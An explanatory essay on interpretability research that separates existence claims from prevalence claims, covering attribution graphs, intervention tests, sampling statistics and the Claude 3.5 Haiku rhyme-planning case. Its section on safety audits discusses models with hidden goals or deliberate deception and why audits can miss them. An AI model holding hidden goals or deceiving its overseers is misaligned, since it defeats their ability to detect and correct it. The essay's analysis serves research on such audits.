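# What One Prompt Can Show: Existence and Prevalence Claims in Interpretability Case Studies

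## Attribution graphs and the two kinds of claim

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural evaluation, which judges a system by its outputs alone. Much of the work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, consists of case studies. Researchers pick one prompt, trace how the model arrived at its answer, and describe the internal steps, or mechanism, they find. Such a study can show that a model is able to compute something in a certain way, but showing how often it does so requires separate evidence.

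The best-known collection of these studies is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Anthropic announced the paper as a set of studies of simple tasks, chosen to represent ten behaviours. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method.

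### Features and the replacement model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation marks) and outputs one new token at a time. It computes each new token using a stack of layers, which are mainly of two kinds. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with large banks of neurons. Both kinds add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it.

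A typical neuron in an MLP layer responds to many unrelated things, so studying what each neuron responds to mostly fails to explain the layer. The usual explanation for this mixing is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them. Researchers therefore look for a different unit, the feature, which tends to be active when a particular concept or pattern is present. They label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most, and the labels can be wrong. In two-digit addition, where researchers can check a feature against every input, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

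To obtain features, the Anthropic team trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), an auxiliary network that reproduces the output of the MLP layers. Each CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, then

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

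Here $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each feature is, JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, the $W$ matrices hold the learned weights, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's estimate of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$. Training minimises the squared gap between the estimate and the true output, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. The penalty keeps most features inactive most of the time, which makes the result readable. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a fair amount of the MLP output.

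Replacing the original model's MLP layers with the CLT produces a replacement model, which is an approximate, more readable copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two using a small 18-layer research model. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones.

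### Why a graph belongs to one prompt

A copy that agrees with the original half the time is an unreliable guide to any particular answer, so researchers correct it for the prompt under study. At each position and layer, they add an error node that supplies the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. They also record the original model's attention patterns on the prompt (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and hold them fixed, together with some scaling factors. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

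The agreement is exact only because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders miss, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that it holds only for the given input, since the error terms are specific to that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

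Fixing the attention patterns also makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The influence of a source feature on a target is the source's activation multiplied by a weight, and these influences add up to the target's input. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can yield millions of connections, so researchers prune the graph, typically removing nine in ten nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group features with related roles by hand. Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which partly explains why the literature has so many single cases.

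The 18-layer model completes the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its initial in the right position, and these feed into features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through the attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph.

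Because attention is held fixed, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature active at the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs. Error nodes can hide just as much. In the graph for a scrambled request for malware, nearly every node over the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

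The errors, the attention patterns and the set of active features all change with the prompt. The active features sometimes change even when one would expect them to stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The same mechanism could therefore recur on a second prompt with different features, and a simple comparison of the two graphs would miss it. In a 2025 review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces". They write that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y.

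### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. That model could produce the same outputs as the original through different mechanisms, so the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it with interventions that suppress, add or swap features inside the original model, then check whether the rest of the computation changes as the graph predicts.

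In the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features by setting them to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group that promotes the letters "DA". Some links were harder to confirm. Suppressing the group for the middle letter "A" barely changed the output until they made the suppression five times as strong.

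Part of this confirmation is built into the method. A CLT feature contributes to many layers, so the experimenter must choose the layer where the intervention ends. Up to that layer, the procedure clamps the MLP outputs to precomputed values. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting feature C, and C promoting some word. The experimenter suppresses A, and B falls. But the link from A to B is direct and uses the same fixed weights that were used to draw the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that its confirmation is "nearly forced". When the intervention ends at the layer where B takes its input, the confirmation is guaranteed. The real test is whether C and the output word also respond. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's actual output as the most important check, and those effects are a good place to start when reading their figures.

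The researchers had other leeway too. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features far outside their normal range to change an answer. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first, though they attach the same warning about direct links to this figure. The local replacement model matched the original reasonably well one layer after a disturbance, but much less well many layers later. A successful output test is therefore good evidence that a group of features mattered for an answer, but weaker evidence for each arrow between those features and the answer.

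### Existence claims and prevalence claims

Suppose a woman looks out at noon and sees a fox cross her garden. If she saw it clearly, she knows that foxes can come out there at midday, but she has learned very little about how often they do. To find out, she would have to decide which days and hours count, then watch during a representative sample of them, including uneventful ones.

Her sighting supports an existence claim. For language models, an existence claim is that a mechanism operates in at least one identified case. A prevalence claim is about how often the mechanism operates across a stated prompt population, the set of inputs the claim covers. "On this prompt, the 18-layer model built 'DAG' from the initials of three words" is an existence claim. "The model builds most acronyms from initials" is a prevalence claim, but it is incomplete because it doesn't specify which acronyms.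 The model can do little except work from the words when an organisation is invented, but it may have memorised the acronym for NASA or the BBC. The rate could therefore be high in one population and low in the other, and the single "DAG" case is compatible with almost any rate above zero.

Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) state the limits of such cases more formally in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Knowing that a certain internal change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt supports a conclusion about that run. Extending the conclusion to other inputs also requires a model of how the inputs are related. Interventions averaged over a set of prompts support a broader claim about their average effect on that set.

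### Other prompts, other models, other behaviours

People who ask whether a finding "generalises" may have any of three things in mind.

A prevalence claim may be about other prompts given to the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives reason for caution about such claims. The researchers compared variants of the same task, such as prompts that ask about the first or the eighth entity they mention. They searched for the circuit, the set of components responsible, in each variant and then tested it on the other. Of 136 pairs, drawn from four tasks and three models, only 43 carried over in both directions, while 86 carried over in one direction and 7 in neither. In the entity task, one model's circuit for the first position scored 0.93 for faithfulness (how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour) on its own variant and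 0.27 on the eighth position. The researchers derived these circuits from sets of 600 prompts, whereas an attribution graph is based on one.

The question may instead be whether a finding holds in other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers study a handful of models and hope to learn about models in general, but they have no agreed idea of what a representative sample would be. He also points out that a mechanism can be the same in two models in some respects and different in others. He followed attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads emerged at a similar stage of training in all of these models, but their position in the network varied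 considerably more. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available for open-weights models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later reported that replications had reproduced many of the original findings, mostly in small models and often with less striking mechanisms.

One open question that Lindsey and colleagues list is whether a model that plans ahead when it writes a rhyme uses the same machinery to plan a paragraph or a piece of code.

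Progress in one direction does not carry over to the others. A team could find a mechanism in twenty models by running the same prompt through each and still not know how common the mechanism is in any of them.

### Nanda's five kinds of claim

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (May 2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, divides claims more finely, into five kinds. The table shows how they apply to the acronym case.

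| Kind of claim | What the researcher asserts | The acronym case in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | X happens in at least one example | On one prompt, the model built "DAG" from initials |
| Systematic | X is common, or holds across a wide range of contexts | The model generally builds acronyms from initials |
| Hedged | The evidence for X is compelling, suggestive or tentative | There is tentative evidence that the model builds acronyms from initials |
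| Narrow | X holds for specified situations | The model builds three-letter acronyms of invented organisations from initials |
| Guarantee | X is always true | The model always builds acronyms from initials |

Existence proofs are existence claims, and systematic claims are prevalence claims that don't give a rate. A guarantee is a prevalence claim with a rate of 100%. Nanda says he includes guarantees only for completeness, since he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning. A writer can hedge or narrow any of these claims. Hedging lowers the stated confidence, while narrowing shrinks the population the claim covers. "There is tentative evidence that the model usually does this" is hedged, but it is still a claim about frequency and needs a count to support it.

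Nanda also warns against cherry-picking, the practice of presenting only the most compelling examples, which he considers especially dangerous with qualitative evidence such as case studies. He asks authors to disclose how selectively they chose their examples and ideally to show some random ones too. His main exception is existence proofs, for which a single example is enough if the result is trustworthy. This makes sense, because choosing an example selectively doesn't make it less real. But an example that rests only on the guaranteed part of an intervention would not meet the trustworthiness condition. The exception also no longer applies once the author or a reader starts to treat the example as typical.

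His own illustration of an existence proof is self-repair, in which a model partly compensates when researchers disable one of its components. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the first known example came from one small model, GPT-2 Small, on a single task, working out who receives something in a sentence. To learn how widespread the effect was, other researchers had to measure it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual attention heads in the model Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary training text, and also tested models of other sizes and families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was imperfect. For each head, the researchers averaged over only the 2% of tokens on which that head had the largest direct effect. This gave them an average strength of repair, which is not the same as the share of cases in which repair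 occurs.

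## What a single prompt can and cannot establish

The "DAG" prompt is enough to refute the claim that language models only repeat acronyms they have memorised and never build one from its parts, because a single counterexample disproves a claim that something never happens. It also shows that the 18-layer model can build an acronym from its parts with the weights it already has. Because those weights are fixed, the model will go through essentially the same steps whenever it gets the same prompt, so anyone with access to it can check the result.

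The case does not show how often the model works this way, or whether anything else contributed to the answer on that prompt. Barez and colleagues point out that when researchers find a computation, it is hard to tell whether it is sufficient for a behaviour or is one of several that jointly produce it. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for cases where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Overdetermination makes failed interventions hard to interpret because, as in self-repair, another mechanism can compensate for the one that researchers suppress, which then looks irrelevant even though it was working.

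The case also does not show that the model usually uses this mechanism. An invented organisation is a good test of whether the model can manage without recall, but the model may rely on recall for a name it has seen thousands of times.

### What makes a case sound

A single example can establish this much only if the mechanism in it is real. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how different kinds of evidence fall short. If the activity in some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, then information about refusal is present there, but the model may not be using it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, then the activity affects refusal, at least under the conditions tested, but it could be one of several routes to refusal. A sound case therefore has to show that a feature affects the original model's output, not just that it is active at the right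 moment.

It also needs controls, because standard methods can find patterns where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The signal in some parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar exercise with BERT, a language model, whose weights had been replaced by random ones. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, the random network still seemed to contain information about whether each review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests removes the simplest of these false findings. Others are too large to be chance but no larger than what the same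 method finds in a random network, so the paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network.

A control for an intervention on one prompt would be an equally strong intervention on unrelated features at the same position. Without this control, researchers can't easily rule out that any intervention of that strength would have changed the answer. A result is more convincing when they correctly predict the new answer, since random damage is unlikely to produce it.

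The labels have to come before the test because someone who sees the effects first can regroup the features until their explanation fits the results. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels in advance and tried to run validation experiments only after choosing a case. This helps keep the test results from influencing which cases they chose, although they acknowledge that the published examples are their successes.

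Repeating the test on a few fresh prompts would greatly reduce the risk of a false positive. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) calculates the effect of such repetition for experiments on people. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, a researcher studying a nonexistent effect needs on average 20 attempts to find it in one participant, 400 to find it in two, and 8,000 to find it in three. Two or three independent successes can therefore make an existence claim very secure, but they provide little information about how common the effect is.

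### How little one success says about frequency

If a case is sound and the researchers drew its prompt at random from a stated population, the chance of finding a mechanism that operates on a share $p$ of that population is $p$. A 95% confidence interval excludes rates that would make the observed result too unlikely, conventionally with a 2.5% cutoff at each end. One success in one attempt excludes only rates below 2.5%. It excludes no high rates, because a rate of 100% would always produce a success, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%.

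Even this is generous, because researchers rarely draw the prompts for case studies at random. They may try many prompts until one gives a clear result, and then the length of the search matters. The chance that a mechanism turns up at least once in $n$ random prompts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a mechanism is present in 1% of prompts, the chance of finding it at least once in 100 tries is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 300 tries, the chance is 95%. A team that searches for a few weeks can therefore expect to find quite rare mechanisms. Unless the team reports how many prompts it tried, readers can't tell whether the published example shows a rare mechanism or one that operates on every prompt.

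The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when a search finds nothing. At the 95% level, the highest rate compatible with zero hits is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is close to $3/n$ unless the sample is small. No hits in 100 random prompts means a rate of at most about 3%, and no hits in 300 means at most about 1%. These limits assume that the method detects the mechanism whenever it operates. If it detects only one instance in ten, no hits in 300 prompts is compatible with a rate as high as about 10%.

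### Why the legible prompts can mislead

Drawing prompts at random doesn't remove the problem if researchers can make sense of only some of the graphs. For example, a model might perform a task with mechanism A on some prompts and mechanism B on all the others, and A might be much easier to see in an attribution graph.

| | Mechanism A | Mechanism B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which it runs | 20% | 80% | 100% |
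| Share of those prompts with a legible graph | 80% | 10% | |
| Prompts that are legible and show it | 16% | 8% | 24% |

Researchers can read 24% of the graphs, and two thirds of those show A. A therefore looks twice as common as B, when it is actually a quarter as common. Each finding would be correct and would pass any intervention test. Collecting more graphs wouldn't help, because about two thirds of a thousand legible graphs would still show A.

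The researchers can't recover the true rates. They would have to divide 16% by 80% and 8% by 10%, but they don't know how legible each mechanism is, because they don't know which one ran on the prompts they failed to understand. They can say only that A runs on between 16% and 92% of prompts, depending on how many of the unreadable 76% used it.

The total of 24% was chosen to be close to a real figure. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They chose those prompts themselves, so the figure may not hold for prompts in general. They then chose the noteworthy cases from among the successes, and call the result "undoubtedly a biased sample". Nobody knows whether the bias is nearly as strong as in the invented example, but there is a specific reason to expect some.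 The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so a mechanism that depends mainly on where the model attends will be harder to see than one that works through the MLP layers.

Published cases can also make a mechanism seem less common than it is. Lindsey and colleagues say that the generalisation they can detect is only a lower bound, since different features may serve the same function on different prompts. A mechanism could therefore be more or less common than the published cases suggest, and we can't tell which from the cases alone.

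### The case for single examples

Case studies can still be a good way to do research despite these limits. Olah and Jermyn defended this kind of work in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), a year before they co-wrote *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with others. They argue that a young field has to find out what the possible explanations are before it can test them against each other. Statistics are good for choosing between a few known hypotheses but much less useful for finding a new one. A physicist in the 1800s who listed every known way for the Sun to produce energy would have left out nuclear physics, and more precise measurements would not have added it.

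They also distrust numbers that researchers adopt too early. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. They say people in interpretability often define a metric, claim that it tracks some property, and then measure it with great care, when the weak point is whether it tracks the property at all. While testing a change to how they extracted features, they got promising summary statistics and realized these were misleading only when they later looked at the features themselves.

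Their reply to the charge of cherry-picking is the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument. The cells Robert Hooke saw through his microscope in the seventeenth century would have been real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

This is a strong defence of existence claims, but it doesn't extend to prevalence. Hooke's drawing could not have shown how much of the living world is made of cells, and Schleiden and Schwann didn't propose that all plants and animals are until the late 1830s. An attribution graph also differs from a drawing of cells in that some of its neatness comes from researchers, who prune it and group its features by hand. Some also comes from the prompt, a risk Olah and Jermyn raise for any method that studies a network together with an input. Their example is saliency maps, pictures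 meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. Some of these look richly structured mostly because the original image was. The evidence that a graph shows something real comes more from the interventions than from how striking the graph looks.

Neuropsychology has a longer record of learning from single cases. It studies people with brain injuries to learn how the normal mind is organised, and some of its most influential evidence comes from individuals. Mazzi and Savazzi (2019), in *The Glamor of Old-Style Single-Case Studies in the Neuroimaging Era*, mention Phineas Gage, whose frontal lobe injury impaired his planning and self-control, and H.M., the most thoroughly studied case of a person unable to form new memories. Single cases appealed to researchers partly because no two injuries are the same. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative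 pathology* notes that the average of a mixed group may describe only some of its members, or none.

Some people with brain damage can read familiar words but not invented ones such as "blick". They also tend to do badly on spoken tasks, such as picking out the first sound of a word, and researchers had proposed that a general difficulty with speech sounds causes the reading problem. *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Nickels, Howard and Best, 2012) describes a patient, H.B., who did as badly on the spoken tasks as many of these patients but read invented words with normal accuracy and speed. If difficulty with speech sounds were enough to cause the reading problem, H.B. should have had it too. His case alone was enough to count against the theory, provided that his results were robust and repeatable and he was not relying on some unusual strategy.

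The same paper also describes a limit of single-patient studies. Some theories predict how two kinds of error should rise and fall together across patients, and data from a single patient cannot test that prediction.

Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017), in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, add that careful case studies are still necessary when large datasets are available. They doubt that pooling 500 brain-imaging studies of "language" teaches much more than pooling 25, because "language" covers many separate processes and adding studies doesn't separate them. A count of how often a model "plans" would have the same weakness unless someone had first worked out what planning consists of on particular prompts.

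Single cases had established that brain damage can impair reading while leaving face recognition intact, and that the reverse also occurs, but not how often either happens. Researchers had usually recruited such patients because of their symptoms, which left out people with similar damage but different symptoms or none. In *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021) instead recruited 64 people according to where a stroke had damaged the brain, and tested their recognition of words, objects and faces. Twenty-two people had deficits in all three categories, 21 had none, and 15 had deficits in two. The other six had a deficit only in recognizing words.

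The older cases were real but not typical. None of the 64 patients had a deficit for faces alone, so the $3/n$ rule puts the rate of such deficits below about 5%. Strictly, this bound holds only for patients like these. Some came from a clinic for people who had lost part of their field of vision, so the sample was not a random draw from everyone who has had such a stroke.

A case study of a language model has one advantage over a case study of a patient. Every prompt to a given model passes through the same weights, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that their patients' minds were organised alike before the injury. But different prompts can use different parts of the network, so having the same weights doesn't guarantee the same mechanism.

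### From existence to prevalence in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have also developed formal methods for getting from existence claims to prevalence claims, partly because a common procedure failed to distinguish the two. In many brain-imaging studies, researchers train a program to tell from a person's brain activity which of two things the person is looking at. They then test whether average accuracy across participants is above 50%, the rate expected from guessing. If it is, they conclude that the effect is typical of people in general.

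Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. A person's true accuracy can't be below 50%, because brain activity can't carry negative information, although a measured accuracy can fall below 50% through bad luck. The true average is therefore above 50% if even one person's true accuracy is. If $a_k$ is the true accuracy for person $k$ and $a_0$ is chance, the test can reject only the hypothesis that $a_k = a_0$ for everyone. Rejecting it shows that $a_k > a_0$ for at least one person, which is an existence claim. In their simulations, the test could easily lead to the conclusion that an effect was typical when only a small minority had it. An average over many prompts can mislead in the same way. If an intervention has a large positive effect on a few prompts and none on the rest, the average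 will still be above zero.

Their remedy is to ask what share of the population has the effect. Suppose that $N$ people each score at least $m$, and that someone without the effect would do so with probability $p(m)$. If the true share is $\gamma$, the chance of this result is at most

$$[(1-\gamma)\,p(m)+\gamma]^N$$

Any $\gamma$ that makes this value smaller than 5% can be ruled out. If ten people out of ten pass a test that someone without the effect would pass 5% of the time, the formula rules out every share up to about 73%. If one person out of one passes it, the formula rules out only a share of exactly zero. Even with flawless evidence from that one person, it rules out only shares below 5%. (The earlier figure of 2.5% is for a two-sided interval.)

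Ince, Paton and colleagues use a simpler method: test each participant separately, count the successes, and allow for false positives. In one simulation, 32 of 50 participants passed, giving an estimated prevalence of 62% (range 47% to 76%). The effect was positive in some people and negative in others and averaged zero across the simulated population, so a study of averages would have missed it. The method estimates how many people would test positive, which excludes those whose effect is too weak to detect.

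Small samples can be useful. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, calculate that 4 successes out of 5, 6 out of 10, 10 out of 20 or 22 out of 50 can each support a lower bound of 25% on prevalence. They say that the method also works for deep neural networks, but not for data from a single participant. If we treat prompts as participants, we could learn more about frequency from five randomly chosen prompts than from the most thorough study of one prompt.

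These methods need a reliable test for the effect in each individual, which a new field usually lacks. Olah and Jermyn's argument and the statisticians' argument therefore apply to different stages of the work. A case study can show researchers what to look for, and once they can recognise it reliably, they can measure how common it is.

Measuring how common a mechanism is also requires deciding what counts as the same mechanism. For comparisons between models, Trott lists five ways in which two mechanisms might correspond. They might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or have a similar geometry. His best example of a mechanism that recurs across models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Induction heads match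 across models in the first four ways, perhaps because copying repeated sequences is so useful for predicting text. For comparisons between two prompts, the most practical standard may be whether the mechanisms do the same job, since the individual features often differ even when the job is the same.

### What a clean audit is worth

In a safety audit, an existence claim can be all that matters. If researchers examine a model for hidden goals or deliberate deception and find one sound case, they have learned something important, however rarely it occurs. Knowing that the problem exists may not let them fix it, since, as Barez and colleagues note, validating a mechanism doesn't guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

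Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding something. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method might "get lucky" and catch a problem but would quite likely miss the computation that mattered. They would treat finding no problems as only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

A negative audit result is strong evidence that a mechanism is absent only if the audit would probably have found it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an audit would find it, if present, a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. A positive result would raise the probability to 100%, but a negative result would lower it only to 7.7%. If the audit would find the mechanism nine times out of ten, a negative result would lower the probability to about 1%.

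Repeating the audit on more prompts helps only if the misses are independent. If the dangerous computation sits in a part of the model that the graphs don't explain, each repetition will miss it for the same reason. Even if a perfect method found nothing in 300 random conversations, the behaviour could still occur in about 1% of all conversations, or 10,000 in every million.

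## The rhyming couplet: the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme

In one of the best-known cases in their study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", choosing the most likely token at each step. The second line had to rhyme with the first and make sense after it.

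A model that writes one token at a time could complete a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could improvise, writing most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and then picking a last word that rhymes and fits what it has written. Or it could plan, in which case it has candidate last words before it starts the line and writes towards one of them.

Planning has two parts, and each needs its own evidence. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance, and that representation causes it to produce the word. In backward planning, the planned word influences the words the model writes before it. A model could do the first without the second if it represented "rabbit" in advance but wrote the rest of the line as it would have anyway.

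According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected a graph with two parallel paths to the last word, one for meaning and one for rhyme.

### The graph for "rabbit"

The graph, traced back from the word "rabbit", runs through the newline token between the two lines. Features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "it". These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, before the model has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features then feed into a group of features at the end of the second line that promotes the word "rabbit".

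Lindsey and colleagues note that the planned-word features seem to be the ordinary features for those words, with no special role in planning, so the graph alone is fairly weak evidence of planning. A poem about a carrot might activate "rabbit" features because of its subject, whether or not the model was going to use the word as a rhyme. "Habit" is harder to explain this way because it has nothing to do with carrots. The researchers changed the features in the original model to test whether they affected its output.

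### Changing the plan

In one set of experiments, the researchers kept "His hunger was like a starving" fixed, changed features on the newline, and looked at how the model finished the line. In another, they made similar changes but let the model rewrite the whole second line, with 500 samples per experiment. The table gives the most common endings, including some where the model added more than one word.

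| Change on the newline | Ending when the rest of the line is fixed | Last word when the model writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
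| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The fixed-line results are good evidence of forward planning. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to "habit", the other candidate in the graph. When they swapped the rhyme, it produced a different animal that fitted the new sound. Neither result looks like the effect of random damage to the model. However, the interventions were strong, since the researchers typically suppressed a feature by setting it to minus ten times its normal activity.

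To test for backward planning, the researchers computed a second graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features appear in it and promote a group of features for comparisons that end in a noun, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" with only "His hunger was" written, the model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

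The "green" results support the same conclusion. With the line fixed, the model had to force the word in, as in "like a starving gremlin green". When it could write the whole line, it usually wrote one that led sensibly to "green", such as "freeing it from the garden's green". The two experiments used different strengths, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. In the Latent Space podcast interview *The Utility of Interpretability*, co-author Emmanuel Ameisen says that the plan affects the whole distribution of lines the model might write, not just the most likely one.

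Even for this one prompt, we don't know how often the model planned its rhyme. The line ends in "rabbit" when the model always takes the most likely token, but only 22% of the sampled lines ended that way. A third ended in "it", which isn't among the candidates in the published diagram of the graph. Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" reduced the share ending in "it" only slightly, to 30%. The model may have improvised the "it" endings, or planned them using features that the researchers didn't find.

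The switch to "habit" is also less regular than the single example suggests. When the model rewrote the whole line with "rabbit" suppressed, the share of lines ending in "habit" fell from 34% to 26%, and more lines ended in "it". Each percentage comes from 500 samples and is accurate to within about four points, but every sample is an attempt at the same poem, so the percentages don't show how the model would handle a different first line.

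### Steering at other positions

The researchers also tested where in the poem the plan had its effect. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". That probability rose only when they intervened at the newline.

Injecting the "green" feature worked only at the newline, several words before the last word, which suggests that the model was looking up a word stored there. A feature that simply pushed the model to say "green" should have worked best right before the last word. The injection is the informative part of the test because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline, so there was nothing to suppress anywhere else.

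Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates three claims in this result: the intervention works at a single position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The second and third claims are the evidence for planning. The first alone is compatible with improvisation, because the single effective position could be right next to the last word, as Jacopin found in small open models. Jacopin also notes that the original test used one poem and that its steering strength is not documented.

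Together, the experiments support two existence claims about this poem: Claude 3.5 Haiku held candidate rhymes at the newline and used them to choose its last word, and one of those candidates also shaped the words leading up to it. Neither claim depends on the word "planning", which some readers may find too grand. Lindsey and colleagues defend the word on the grounds that the model held several alternatives and that nudging it towards one of them changed what it wrote.

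### How many poems?

The study contains four levels of evidence, which cover different numbers of poems and measure different things.

| Evidence | Poems | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs, interventions and position test | 1 | Whether a planned word can affect the line |
| Resampled lines, 500 per experiment | 1 | How the last word varies over repeated attempts at the same poem |
| Injected words, which ended the line in 70% of cases | 25 | How often the model writes towards a word that researchers put in |
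| Planned-word features, found in "about half" of poems | Not stated | How often the method finds signs of a plan |

The third level is easy to overlook. The original study analyzed only one prompt in detail, but its evidence came from more than one. A research team's project report on Manifund, a project funding site, nevertheless describes the evidence as coming from a single prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and without injection the model's second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Across the sample, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

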